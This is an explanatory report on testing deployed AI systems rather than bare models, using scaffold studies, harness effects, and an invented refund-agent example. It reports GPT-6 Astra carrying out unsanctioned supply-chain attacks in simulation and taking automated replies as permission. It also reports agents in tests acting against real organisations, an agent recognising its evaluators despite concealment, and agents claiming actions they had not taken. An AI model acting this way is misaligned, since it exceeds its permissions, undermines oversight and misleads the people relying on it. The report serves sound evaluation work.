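Averaged over all benchmarks, the models answered safely 75.9% of the time when called directly, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Gringras had decided beforehand to treat differences within 2 points as negligible, and both of these drops are smaller than that. With map-reduce, the models answered safely 68.6% of the time, 7.3 points lower than when called directly, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

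The average change with the critic combines larger changes in both directions. On BBQ, models with the critic chose "unknown" more often. This was right for passages that don't contain the answer, where accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, but for passages that do contain it, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. On TruthfulQA, scores rose 4.1 points with the critic. If the shop added a critic to its refund agent, the agent might likewise pay fewer improper refunds and turn down more proper ones, with little change in its overall score.

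### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. Take an invented item in the style of BBQ: a nurse and an engineer arrived late for a meeting, and the question is who had forgotten about it. The options are the nurse, the engineer, and "cannot be determined", which is correct. Map-reduce would handle it like this:

1. The model receives the whole item, options included, and writes sub-questions such as "What does the passage suggest about each person?"
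2. Separate calls to the model, known as workers, each receive one sub-question. They don't see the options, so nothing tells them that "cannot be determined" is an acceptable answer, and they treat the task as an open question.
3. A final call, the reducer, receives the original item with its options, together with the workers' answers, and makes the choice. If a worker has guessed that it was the nurse, the reducer now has a wrong answer to build on.

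Gringras recorded the input to each call in a sample of 150 map-reduce runs, half of which began with visible answer options. The options reached none of the 150 first workers, 3 of 148 second workers and 5 of 125 third workers.

He then ran a version that gave every worker the options, using five models and 200 questions. Opus 4.6 had answered 189 safely when called directly and 157 under ordinary map-reduce. With the options restored, it answered 186 safely. DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.2 regained between 40% and 66% of their losses. Llama 4 stayed at 143, compared with 158 when called directly. Losing the options therefore seems to explain most of the drop in safe answers for some models and none of it for another. This explanation is uncertain because the new version also told the workers to consider the options, and that instruction could have had a separate effect.

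The shop could see a similar failure, though not this exact one, because customers don't send a refund agent multiple-choice questions. In Gringras's scaffold, the workers received the benchmark's general instructions but not all the details of the individual question. A refund agent built the same way might pass the refund policy to every worker and still let one of them approve a payment without having seen the customer's statement that she bought the coat last year. Gringras recommends that auditors trace how much of the safety-critical text reaches the last calls in the chain.

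The type of scaffold isn't enough to predict how much a score will drop. In a small check with DeepSeek on 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lost 28 points. A map-reduce chain built with LangChain, a toolkit for building such systems, let its workers see the original question and lost only 4 points on the same set.

### Opposite movements on the same questions

The effect of map-reduce also depends on the model. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each model resisted agreeing with the user on the sycophancy benchmark.

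| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Change, direct to map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

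The average hardly changed, though Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. A company that chose Opus 4.6 for its direct score and then built a product on this scaffold would have had a more sycophantic system than if it had chosen GPT-5.2 or Mistral. Gemini is missing from the table because Gringras discarded its answers after discovering that they came from an older version, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

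One possible cause is that the models sometimes copied the user's political leaning, values or opinions into their sub-questions. Opus 4.6 did this on about half the items and Llama 4 on about a quarter. Answers were sycophantic 74.6% of the time when a model had done this and 60.3% when it had not. Gringras noticed the pattern after the fact and does not claim it is causal.

### The format of the question

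Because of the lost options, Gringras tested how much the format matters by itself. He gave five models 220 questions, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. On the sycophancy questions, the models resisted agreeing with the user in 33.7% of answers with options and 53.3% without. Scores were also higher without options on TruthfulQA (85.0% versus 79.3%) and BBQ (99.2% versus 94.3%), but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These gaps of roughly 5 to 20 points are about as large as many of the scaffold effects.

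The question format can change which model looks better. GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.6 on the multiple-choice sycophancy questions, 57.1% to 42.1%, but Opus 4.6 did better on the open ones, 75.0% to 60.0%.

Gringras fixed the design of this experiment before he collected the data but did not pre-register it. He also had to score the two formats differently. A program can read the chosen letter from a multiple-choice answer, but another AI model had to judge the open answers. The open format is closer to what the shop's customers would type, but its grader is less certain, so part of each gap may come from the judge.

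### Limits of the experiment

Gringras describes his scaffolds as reasonable defaults and warns that they are simpler than those in commercial products. They had no long-term memory and no access to outside documents, and his ReAct agent had so little to work with that it resembled a model told to think step by step. Its near-zero effect is weak evidence about an agent that searches company records and pays refunds. Each scaffold also had its own internal instructions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the structure.

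The benchmarks cover bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals, but leave out more dangerous behaviour such as help with cyberattacks. "Safe" means something different on each benchmark, so the pooled loss of 7.3 points depends on this mix. The method also has a conflict, because Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test. Without Opus 4.6, the loss under map-reduce shrinks to 5.6 points, which is still substantial, but he asks for an independent team to repeat the work with software built using another model.

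### Fixed models under four system prompts

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is everything built around it (including prompts, tools and memory), and C is the context, such as who the users are and who oversees the system. A test of M alone can't determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference. Their example is two medical services that no test of the model could distinguish, because both use the same one. One service passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model, and the other first makes the model ask about medical history and allergies.

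The argument is sound but doesn't show how large the differences are in practice. To find out, Vishwarupe and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout under four system prompts. The first was a plain chatbot prompt. The second told the model to clarify vague requests before answering, the third to propose a plan and wait for confirmation, and the fourth to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer.

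The study used 15 medical, legal and technical questions, of which 12 left out important information and 3 were complete. Each of the three models answered every question under each of four prompts, giving 180 transcripts. Two raters, who did not know which prompt had produced which transcript, scored each from 0 to 2 on whether the model asked for missing information, let the user steer its approach, and helped the user check the answer. Where the raters disagreed, the lower score counted. The table shows the averages for the incomplete questions, each based on 12 transcripts.

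| Model | Behaviour | Plain | Clarify | Plan | Help to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Asks for missing information | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.25 |
| | Lets the user steer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| | Helps the user check | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | Asks for missing information | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| | Lets the user steer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
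| | Helps the user check | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Asks for missing information | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| | Lets the user steer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Helps the user check | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Claude scored at the top of the scale in all 12 transcripts under the fourth prompt, which asked for help with checking, while GPT-4o's average didn't change. Llama gave the most help under the plain prompt, though with so few transcripts that difference could be chance. Claude offered far less help with checking than Llama under the plain prompt but far more under the fourth, so a ranking based on one prompt would have misled anyone using the other.

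The study is small, and Vishwarupe and colleagues call it a proof of principle. The fourth prompt asked for exactly what the raters were scoring, so Claude's result mostly shows that Claude follows such instructions. Raters might also have guessed the prompt when a reply stated its confidence level. The scores record whether a model offered a way to check its answer, not whether the check would have caught a mistake.

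### One model, two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%

The software around a model can change a capability score even more. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for the model. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets every model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

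Those two figures come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness. Two settings lower, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. Even with reasoning set to "none", it reached 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness. On this benchmark, keeping the right information between moves helped Astra more than any amount of extra reasoning without it.

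OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%. News outlets compared that figure with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement, but part of the apparent jump to 99.9% came from the change of harness.

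OpenAI argued in July that testers should use the memory settings of its own products, since customers use the model that way. Those settings raise its scores, so OpenAI has an interest in their use, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness so that it can compare all companies' models through the same minimal interface, and now plans to report both results with clear labels. Reporting both seems right, because buyers need the Standard score to choose between models, and the score with OpenAI's settings shows what Astra can do inside OpenAI's products.

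### The case for testing bare models

The strongest reason to keep testing models with little added software is that it makes their scores easier to compare. If every company tested its model inside its own best harness, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from the model or from better software. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, favors testing whole systems but acknowledges this problem, comparing it to concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator.

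Testing the bare model also makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. Suppose the refund agent refunds a coat that the policy excludes. If the model also misjudges the case when given only the policy and the customer's message, the shop may need a better model. If it judges correctly, the fault probably lies in the tool or the scaffold. Without his direct calls to the model, Gringras could not have known that the scaffold had caused the low map-reduce score.

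Testing the bare model also takes less work. A single model may serve thousands of products, and its developer can test it once for dangerous knowledge, using specialists whom no shop could hire. The work grows quickly when testers try combinations of models and harnesses. *ClawsBench* has 33 conditions, which combine six models, four harnesses and two kinds of extra instructions that can be switched on or off. Running each of its 44 tasks once under every condition would take 1,452 runs.

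Burnell and colleagues reply that outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest of the system, because developers often don't disclose how their systems work, and that a score for the model alone would not represent the system in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept the value of comparison but think researchers have put it ahead of validity. They suggest testing every model in the same few fixed scaffolds. This would help, but Gringras found losses of 28 and 4 points with two versions of map-reduce, so a standard scaffold may still poorly predict performance in a product with a similar design.

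### How far the evidence goes

Gringras's data give some support to bare-model scores, but the averages hide differences between models. Two of his three scaffolds made almost no difference on average, and the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The 0.5% measures each scaffold's average effect, so Llama 4's gains cancel out Opus 4.6's losses. The 15.1% is large partly because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, with direct scores of 90.8% on BBQ and 33.8% on sycophancy.

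The evidence gives much less support for applying a bare-model score to a particular product. Large changes in both directions appear in Gringras's map-reduce results, on ARC-AGI-3 and in the attacks on science agents. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that evidence about a model sets an upper limit on what one can claim for a system built on it, but a system can be safer than its bare model as well as less safe. Llama 4, for example, became less sycophantic under map-reduce, and Claude became more helpful with checking when its prompt asked for it.

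If a model can do something dangerous without tools, a product built on it may well be able to do it too, unless a safeguard prevents it. A model's failure is much weaker evidence of what the product can do. Astra's 62.7%, for example, would have seriously underestimated what the same model could do with better memory. Asking a model how it would behave provides even weaker evidence. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that such answers can change with irrelevant differences in wording, and that agents produce substantially different outputs from the models they run on.

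How much these differences matter to users is still uncertain. Gringras, and Vishwarupe and colleagues, each compared one test with another, but neither study checked which result was closer to how a system performed in service. Even without that answer, the shop can use the published scores to shortlist models, and then run its refund cases on the agent it has built.

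## What must the tested configuration contain?

The shop in the invented example can't rely on a score for the bare model, so it has to test the refund agent itself. Before testing, it needs a written record of everything the agent consists of, because any setting left out could differ between the test and the live service without anyone noticing.

### The list, filled in for the refund agent

The table describes the refund agent as it stood on 3 March. All the entries are made up.

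| What to fix and record | Refund agent, 3 March |
|---|---|
| Model version | Dated release of 12 January, run by the model's own developer |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, medium reasoning effort |
| System prompt | Version 14, full text on file |
| Tools and permissions | Order lookup (the customer's own orders only); refund tool (up to $150 per order) |
| Retrieval data | Refund policy and help pages, as copied on 1 March |
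| Memory | Current conversation, plus a summary of the customer's last three |
| Scaffold version | Release 2.3, at most eight model calls per customer message |
| Filters | Check on uploaded files for hidden instructions; check on replies for card numbers |
| Human approval | A member of staff approves any refund above $80 |
| User access route | Chat window on the website, logged-in customers |

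The tested configuration must include the model's version as well as its name, because a provider can release a newer version under the same name. If the shop records only the name, it won't know in May whether customers still get the model it tested in March. The configuration must also name the company that runs the model. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, guidance that nine national governments and the European Union developed together, different companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. One might accept shorter inputs, for example, or store the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. The Network suggests running a few cases first and comparing the results with the developer's published scores, since a large gap may mean something is wrong with the service.

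Sampling settings control how a model chooses among possible next words. At a temperature of zero it almost always takes the most likely one, and at higher temperatures it takes less likely ones more often. If the shop runs its agent at 0.7 but a tester uses zero to get more consistent results, the test will miss some of the rarer replies that customers get, which may include improper refunds. Even at zero the replies vary somewhat, partly because of how the provider groups requests for processing. Reasoning effort sets how much the model works through a problem before it answers. Higher effort generally improves performance but costs more, so a test at high effort may overstate how well the agent performs when the shop runs it at medium.

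The shop is more likely to test an outdated system prompt, such as version 12 after it has moved on to version 14, than to test the agent with no system prompt at all. It should keep the prompt's full text, since one added sentence ("be generous with loyal customers") could change how many refunds the agent pays, and a version number alone doesn't show which sentence changed.

Retrieval data means the documents the system looks up and passes to the model. If the refund limit is now 30 days but the test agent reads last year's policy, which allowed 60, the tester will count many improper refunds and may blame the model. The opposite mistake is harder to spot. A tester might supply one clean copy of the current policy while the live agent searches a folder that still contains the old one. The test would then miss a fault that customers will encounter.

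If the tested agent has no memory, it treats every customer as new, so testers can't see how past interactions affect its decisions. The live agent, for example, may remember giving a customer a goodwill refund last week and treat that as a reason to give another.

If the test agent has no working refund tool, it can only write that it has paid, and testers can't compare its words with its actions. They need to because agents sometimes claim to have done things they haven't. Testers also need to record permissions. If the tester's account has a limit of $1,000 and the live agent's limit is $150, a mistake could look far more expensive in testing than it could be in service.

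The scaffold needs a version number because changing what the software keeps between calls can completely change the result, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. If a new release of the refund agent's scaffold drops older messages, the agent might lose the one in which a customer mentioned that she had worn the coat.

Filters and human approval can each stop a payment after the model makes a bad decision. If the tester leaves them out, the results will include refunds that the product would have stopped. Idealising them is also misleading. For example, the tester might play the approving employee and read every request carefully, while the shop's real employee approves forty an hour on a Saturday evening. The record should therefore state who approves a payment, what they see, and roughly how long they have.

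The tested configuration must include the access route, which is easy to overlook. Testers often send requests straight to the software behind a product because this is faster than typing into a website. But the website may check who is logged in, limit the length of messages, or automatically pass the customer's order number to the agent. If the shop also has a phone app that runs an older release, testing through the website cannot establish for certain how the app behaves.

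The shop won't be able to complete every entry. The model's developer may run undisclosed filters or change how it serves the model without notice. In that case the shop can write "unknown", with the date and whatever the developer has stated publicly. Readers can then at least see which parts of the system the shop could not hold constant.

The test has its own configuration, and the Network recommends recording the exact version of the test code, along with the prompt templates and scoring settings. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an SC Media commentary for companies that buy security tests, gives a practical reason. If an evaluator discovers after three months that its test software was set up incorrectly, the buyer will want to know whether its own runs used the faulty set-up, and the evaluator can't answer without a record for each run.

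### The Llama 4 version on the leaderboard

An example from April 2025 shows why the model version belongs on the list. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That score put it in second place, but developers could download only a different version. Meta had mentioned in its launch materials that it had optimised the ranked version for conversation, which many readers missed.

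LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customised to appeal to human voters. It published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons so people could read the answers. It also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it first appeared in about 32nd place, and said it was updating its policies to support fair, reproducible evaluations.

Visitors did prefer the experimental version, and 1417 was an accurate score for it. People then mistakenly applied that score to another version with almost the same name. A shop that picked Maverick because it ranked second would have built its agent on a model that voters liked much less.

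### Building a faithful test environment

Once the shop has its list, it needs a test environment that matches the list and lets the agent run without paying out real money. Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI) gives advice on this in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (July 2026), which covers access, memory, tools and isolation. Its examples of customer-service failures include a chatbot inventing a refund policy and an agent processing the wrong refund or exceeding its permissions.

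Singapore AISI recommends that evaluators access the system the same way its users do, with all the relevant tools and filters in place. For the refund agent, this means using a private copy of the website's chat window and a set of test accounts. If the copy would take too long to build, the tester could send requests directly to the agent's software, but would then have to add whatever the website normally adds, such as the customer's identity.

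Session state is everything the system carries over from earlier in a conversation or from previous conversations, so the test accounts need histories. One customer might have returned three coats this year, and another might be trying again with a new story after being refused a refund yesterday. The tester should also reset these histories between runs. Otherwise a refund the agent pays in run 5 will carry over into run 6, and the two runs will test different configurations.

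Reproducing the tools takes the most work. Singapore AISI asks evaluators to replicate how the system connects to its tools, and to reproduce the tools' outputs faithfully. A tester could do this for the refund agent as follows:

1. Record what the live order system and payment service send back for ordinary requests, and remove customers' personal details.
2. Build a stand-in for each service that replies in the same format and at about the same speed.
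3. Give the stand-ins a shared set of accounts, so that when the agent pays a refund, the next order lookup shows it. A stand-in that always replies "no refunds so far" could lead the agent to pay the same customer twice, and the fault would be the tester's.
4. Make the stand-ins fail sometimes. Singapore AISI warns that tools may return malformed outputs or become unavailable. If the payment service takes too long to answer, the agent might try again and pay double, or tell the customer that the money is on its way when it isn't.
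5. After each run, compare the final state of the accounts with what the agent told the customer.

Singapore AISI's last recommendation is to isolate the test enough that it can't affect live systems or connected services in unexpected ways. The test agent shouldn't have a password for the real payment account, even if nobody expects it to use one. Its emails should go to an address the tester controls, because a message about a refund that never happened would confuse a real customer.

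### Realism against isolation

These recommendations partly conflict, because connecting a test environment to more of the outside world makes it more realistic but less safe. The conflict is fairly mild for a refund agent, since a stand-in for a payment service can be very accurate. It is much worse for tests of whether a model can break into computer networks, because real attackers use the internet.

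The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave agents internet access in such tests so that they would have the same tools as an attacker, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real people and organisations. In other cases in 2026, misconfigured test environments let models reach real organisations by accident. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents in July, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. It paused its external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and added safeguards before resuming them.

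UK AISI also paused its riskiest tests. Before resuming, it tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs the tests and their environments. It ran a later test of hacking ability with internet access turned off.

But isolation makes some results less reliable. A sealed environment contains clues that it is a test, and a model that notices them may behave differently. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness". The International Network warns that a model can have it without mentioning it, so searching the transcripts for remarks such as "this looks like a test" will not find every case. In April 2026, UK AISI ran an OpenClaw agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide such clues from it. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and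 reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

The agent could recognize the test much more easily from the shop's data, for example if every customer is called "Test User" and every order costs exactly $10. Plausible names, untidy order histories and ordinary spelling mistakes would make the test harder to recognize, and none of them requires a connection to a live system.

The tested configuration needs to isolate the agent, because telling it to stay inside the test is not enough. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November 2026, cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limiting the agent's permissions, using passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. The guidance is for tests of hacking ability, but its reasoning also applies to less dangerous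 agents. An instruction not to use the live payment account works only if the agent follows instructions, which is one of the things the shop is testing.

Testers can also add realism in stages. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*, a Spanish-language commentary, proposes starting with simulated networks and invented targets, then moving to monitored environments with approved destinations and decoy data. Access to outside systems would come last and only in exceptional cases, with a list of permitted destinations and human approval. The commentary offers no evidence that this works better, but the order seems sensible because a fault that appears in the first stage does little harm.

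For the refund agent, the stages could be the stand-in payment service, then the test mode that many payment companies offer, and finally a small trial in which staff act as customers and the agent can pay them at most $5. The staff trial would be a poor measure of how often the agent makes mistakes, since staff know the policy and have no reason to cheat, but it could reveal any differences between the real payment service and the stand-in.

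### Three questions with different set-ups

Testers need a different set-up for each of three questions: what a model could do, what a product will do, and how much its safeguards help. Even testing a perfect copy of the live system won't answer all three.

| Question | Safeguards | Effort to draw out the behaviour | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could the model do? | Off | As strong as the tester can manage | A minimum for the model's ability, under the test's conditions |
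| What will the product do? | On, as customers get it | Only what users would plausibly try | This configuration, on these cases |
| How much do the safeguards reduce? | Off in one run and on in the other | The same in both runs | The difference that the safeguards make on these cases |

A reader who sees only a percentage can't tell whether safeguards were on or off during the test. The International Network therefore asks evaluators to document which setting they used, justify the choice, and record any attempts to get round the safeguards.

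### What the model could do

To measure a model's abilities, testers use elicitation, which the EU's Code of Practice also calls for. The Network describes it as an experimental process of adjusting prompts, reasoning effort and other settings. Its main advice is to avoid reporting a score on the same cases that the tester used to find the best settings, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

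Suppose the shop wants to know how well its model could spot forbidden refund requests with the best possible instructions, and has written 300 cases. Following the Network's advice, it would divide them into three sets with no overlap:

- The exploratory set has 5 cases, which the tester reads closely to see how the model goes wrong.
- The tuning set has 220 cases, for trying out different instructions and settings.
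- The evaluation set has 75 cases. The tester doesn't look at these until the settings are final, and reports only this score.

If the tester tries 40 versions of the instructions on all 300 cases and reports the best result, that result will be partly luck, because one of the 40 is likely to suit those particular cases. Testing the chosen version on a separate evaluation set removes this advantage. The Network suggests using 70–80% of the cases for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, but calls this a rule of thumb, since the number of cases in each set matters more than the percentage. It also recommends recording the settings that the tester tried and rejected, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

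The Network wrote this guidance for automated tests of models and leaves problems specific to agents to other documents, though it says much of the advice also applies to agents. The advice about separate sets does, because a shop that rewrites its system prompt until its agent passes every test case has also used those cases for tuning, and needs new ones before it reports a score.

An agent's results also depend on how long the tester lets it work. UK AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing power changes both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve. An agent may therefore fail a task only because the tester stopped it too early.

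For this reason, a capability test can more easily show that a model can do something than that it can't. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes successful tests as setting a lower bound on what the system can do. It adds that it is unclear how far a capability in one context carries over to another.

UK AISI's test of hacking ability in December 2026 shows both limits. The institute built a simulated company network with strong defences and turned off the models' cyber safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 of its runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human help could have improved the results, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*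 (2026) notes. But the network had no human defenders, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The success is therefore a lower bound for an attack on that network from that starting position, and doesn't show that the model could break into a real company with security staff on duty. Readers can allow for the set-up error only because the institute found and disclosed it.

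AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also states that its results do not reflect performance with the safeguards used in public deployment.

### What the product will do

To find out how the product will behave, the tester leaves everything as customers will get it. Better instructions would spoil this test, because customers will use the agent with its current ones. The tester still needs a little elicitation to make sure that a bad result reflects the product and not a fault in the test.

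Testing a whole product can reveal faults that no test of its model would find. In July 2025, experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. They had early access to learn how it worked, and later tested the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found two new security weaknesses in the software around the model and at first believed that the product's other protections made them harmless. They then discovered that an attacker could get past those protections by combining the weaknesses with a trick that misleads the agent. If they had checked only the software, they might have dismissed the weaknesses.

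If the refund agent pays almost no improper refunds in a test of the product as shipped, the shop still can't tell whether the model judges requests well or the staff catch its mistakes. This matters if the shop later wants to save money by raising the approval limit from $80 to $150.

### How much the safeguards reduce

To separate the two, the shop can run the same cases with the safeguards on and off, changing nothing else. Suppose it uses the 200 forbidden requests from its March test, with the stand-in payment service connected throughout. If the agent pays 30 of them with the uploaded-file check and staff approval both off, and 6 with both on, the safeguards have prevented 24 of 30 improper payments, or 80%.

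The shop can then turn off one safeguard at a time. All the numbers here are invented. A real test would need repeated runs because the agent won't behave the same way each time.

| Set-up | Improper refunds paid, of 200 |
|---|---|
| Both safeguards off | 30 |
| File check only | 25 |
| Staff approval only | 8 |
| Both safeguards on | 6 |

The shop now knows that the figure in its March record is low mainly because of staff approval, which depends on employees who may be ill, busy or new. It also knows that raising the approval limit could be expensive.

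The shop should also test the agent on requests that the policy allows, because a safeguard that blocks everything would otherwise look excellent. If the agent pays 188 of 200 proper refunds with the safeguards off and 170 with them on, the safeguards have cost 18 customers money they were owed. Whether that is acceptable depends on the sums and on how easily those customers can appeal.

"Safeguards off" needs a precise description. A tester can switch off a filter or skip an approval, but a model's trained tendency to refuse some requests is part of the model. The 30 improper payments in the example happened despite that tendency. Another tester, who would also describe the safeguards as off, might use a version of the model that its developer has trained to refuse less, and would probably get a higher number.

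A fixed set of cases also tends to overstate how well safeguards work against a determined person. The 200 customers in the test each ask once or follow a script, while a real fraudster whose first false receipt fails can change it and try again. UK AISI announced in February 2026 that it had developed an automated technique for finding ways round even the best-defended systems. The 80% figure would apply to customers who behave like the test cases. To claim more, the shop would need a separate test in which people or software try to beat the safeguards.

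### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

People could easily apply a result from September 2026 to the wrong question. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested whether the model would attack software outside its task when asked to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting harmful code in software that others will install) in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

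The whole environment was simulated, with other language models producing the responses to Astra's actions, so no real attack took place. AISI had also turned off Astra's cyber classifiers, filters designed to block this kind of activity. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that this let the institute measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes.

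The figure is good evidence that Astra attempted more attacks than its predecessors in these simulations. This helps anyone deciding how much to depend on the classifiers, since a product whose model often attempts attacks needs filters that rarely fail. The figure doesn't measure the limit of Astra's ability, because the institute didn't ask for the attacks or try to make them succeed.

The test also doesn't measure how often the shipped product carries out such attacks, because customers get Astra with its classifiers on and most of them use it for something other than cybersecurity evaluations. The main limitation the institute names is simulation awareness, meaning that Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. This could have made it more reckless if it concluded that nothing was real, or more careful if it suspected that someone was watching.

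The absence of a human in the simulation also matters. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Some of those attacks might have been stopped in a company where an employee answers such requests and says no, though the simulation may be fairly realistic for a company where nobody reads them.

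Assuming that the rate for the shipped product is zero would be just as wrong. OpenAI designed its safeguards to block this behaviour, but their design doesn't show how often they succeed. To learn how much they reduce the 29.2%, a tester would have to rerun the same simulations with the classifiers on.

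## Which test cases show how the system will behave in use?

Once the refund agent's configuration is fixed, the shop has to decide which customers and requests to test it on. It might want to know how often the agent will pay an improper refund next month, or whether a determined fraudster could ever make it pay one. These questions need different test cases, and the failure rate on one set doesn't answer the other question.

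### Representative, adversarial and rare severe cases

Representative cases resemble what users send, in roughly the same proportions. A tester can draw them at random from past conversations, and the share that fail is an estimate of how often users will run into a failure. Adversarial cases are ones the tester picks because they are likely to make the system fail, such as a forged receipt with hidden instructions. Rare severe cases come up with few users, but a mistake in one could do great harm, such as when a man asks where his former partner's order was delivered. Adversarial and rare severe cases can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is, because the tester decided how many to include.

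Suppose the shop tests 200 forbidden refund requests and 200 ordinary conversations. The agent pays 6 of the forbidden requests, as it did in March, and pays too much in 1 of the ordinary conversations. That makes 7 failures in 400, or 1.75%. But if past chats show that only 4% of customers ask for a forbidden refund, the rate to expect in service is much lower:

0.04 × 3% + 0.96 × 0.5% = 0.6%

Adding forbidden requests to the test would raise the 1.75% but barely change the 0.6%. The calculation works only if the shop knows how common each kind of request is. The shop can't learn from past chats how many fraudsters will try a new trick next month, so it should report its adversarial results separately.

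Data from OpenAI show that a model's rate of misbehavior on test prompts can be far from its rate in actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for GPT-5.4. The test used "challenging prompts", which are real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

| Type of disallowed content | Unsafe answers to challenging prompts | Rate in use, per 100,000 answers |
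|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

Judging by the challenging-prompt scores, violence was the biggest problem, but in use sexual content was eight times as common. The two zeros were also misleading, since both behaviours occurred in use. Representative samples, on the other hand, can miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of a million will probably not include it.

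### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI described a way to estimate rates in use before release, which it calls Deployment Simulation. It works like this:

1. The team draws conversations at random from a model already in service, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The new model writes the next reply in place of the old model's.
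3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed.
4. The team fixes the instructions for a grader, which is another AI model, and the grader labels each reply for each listed behaviour. The share of replies with a behaviour is the forecast for that behaviour.
5. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the result with the forecast.

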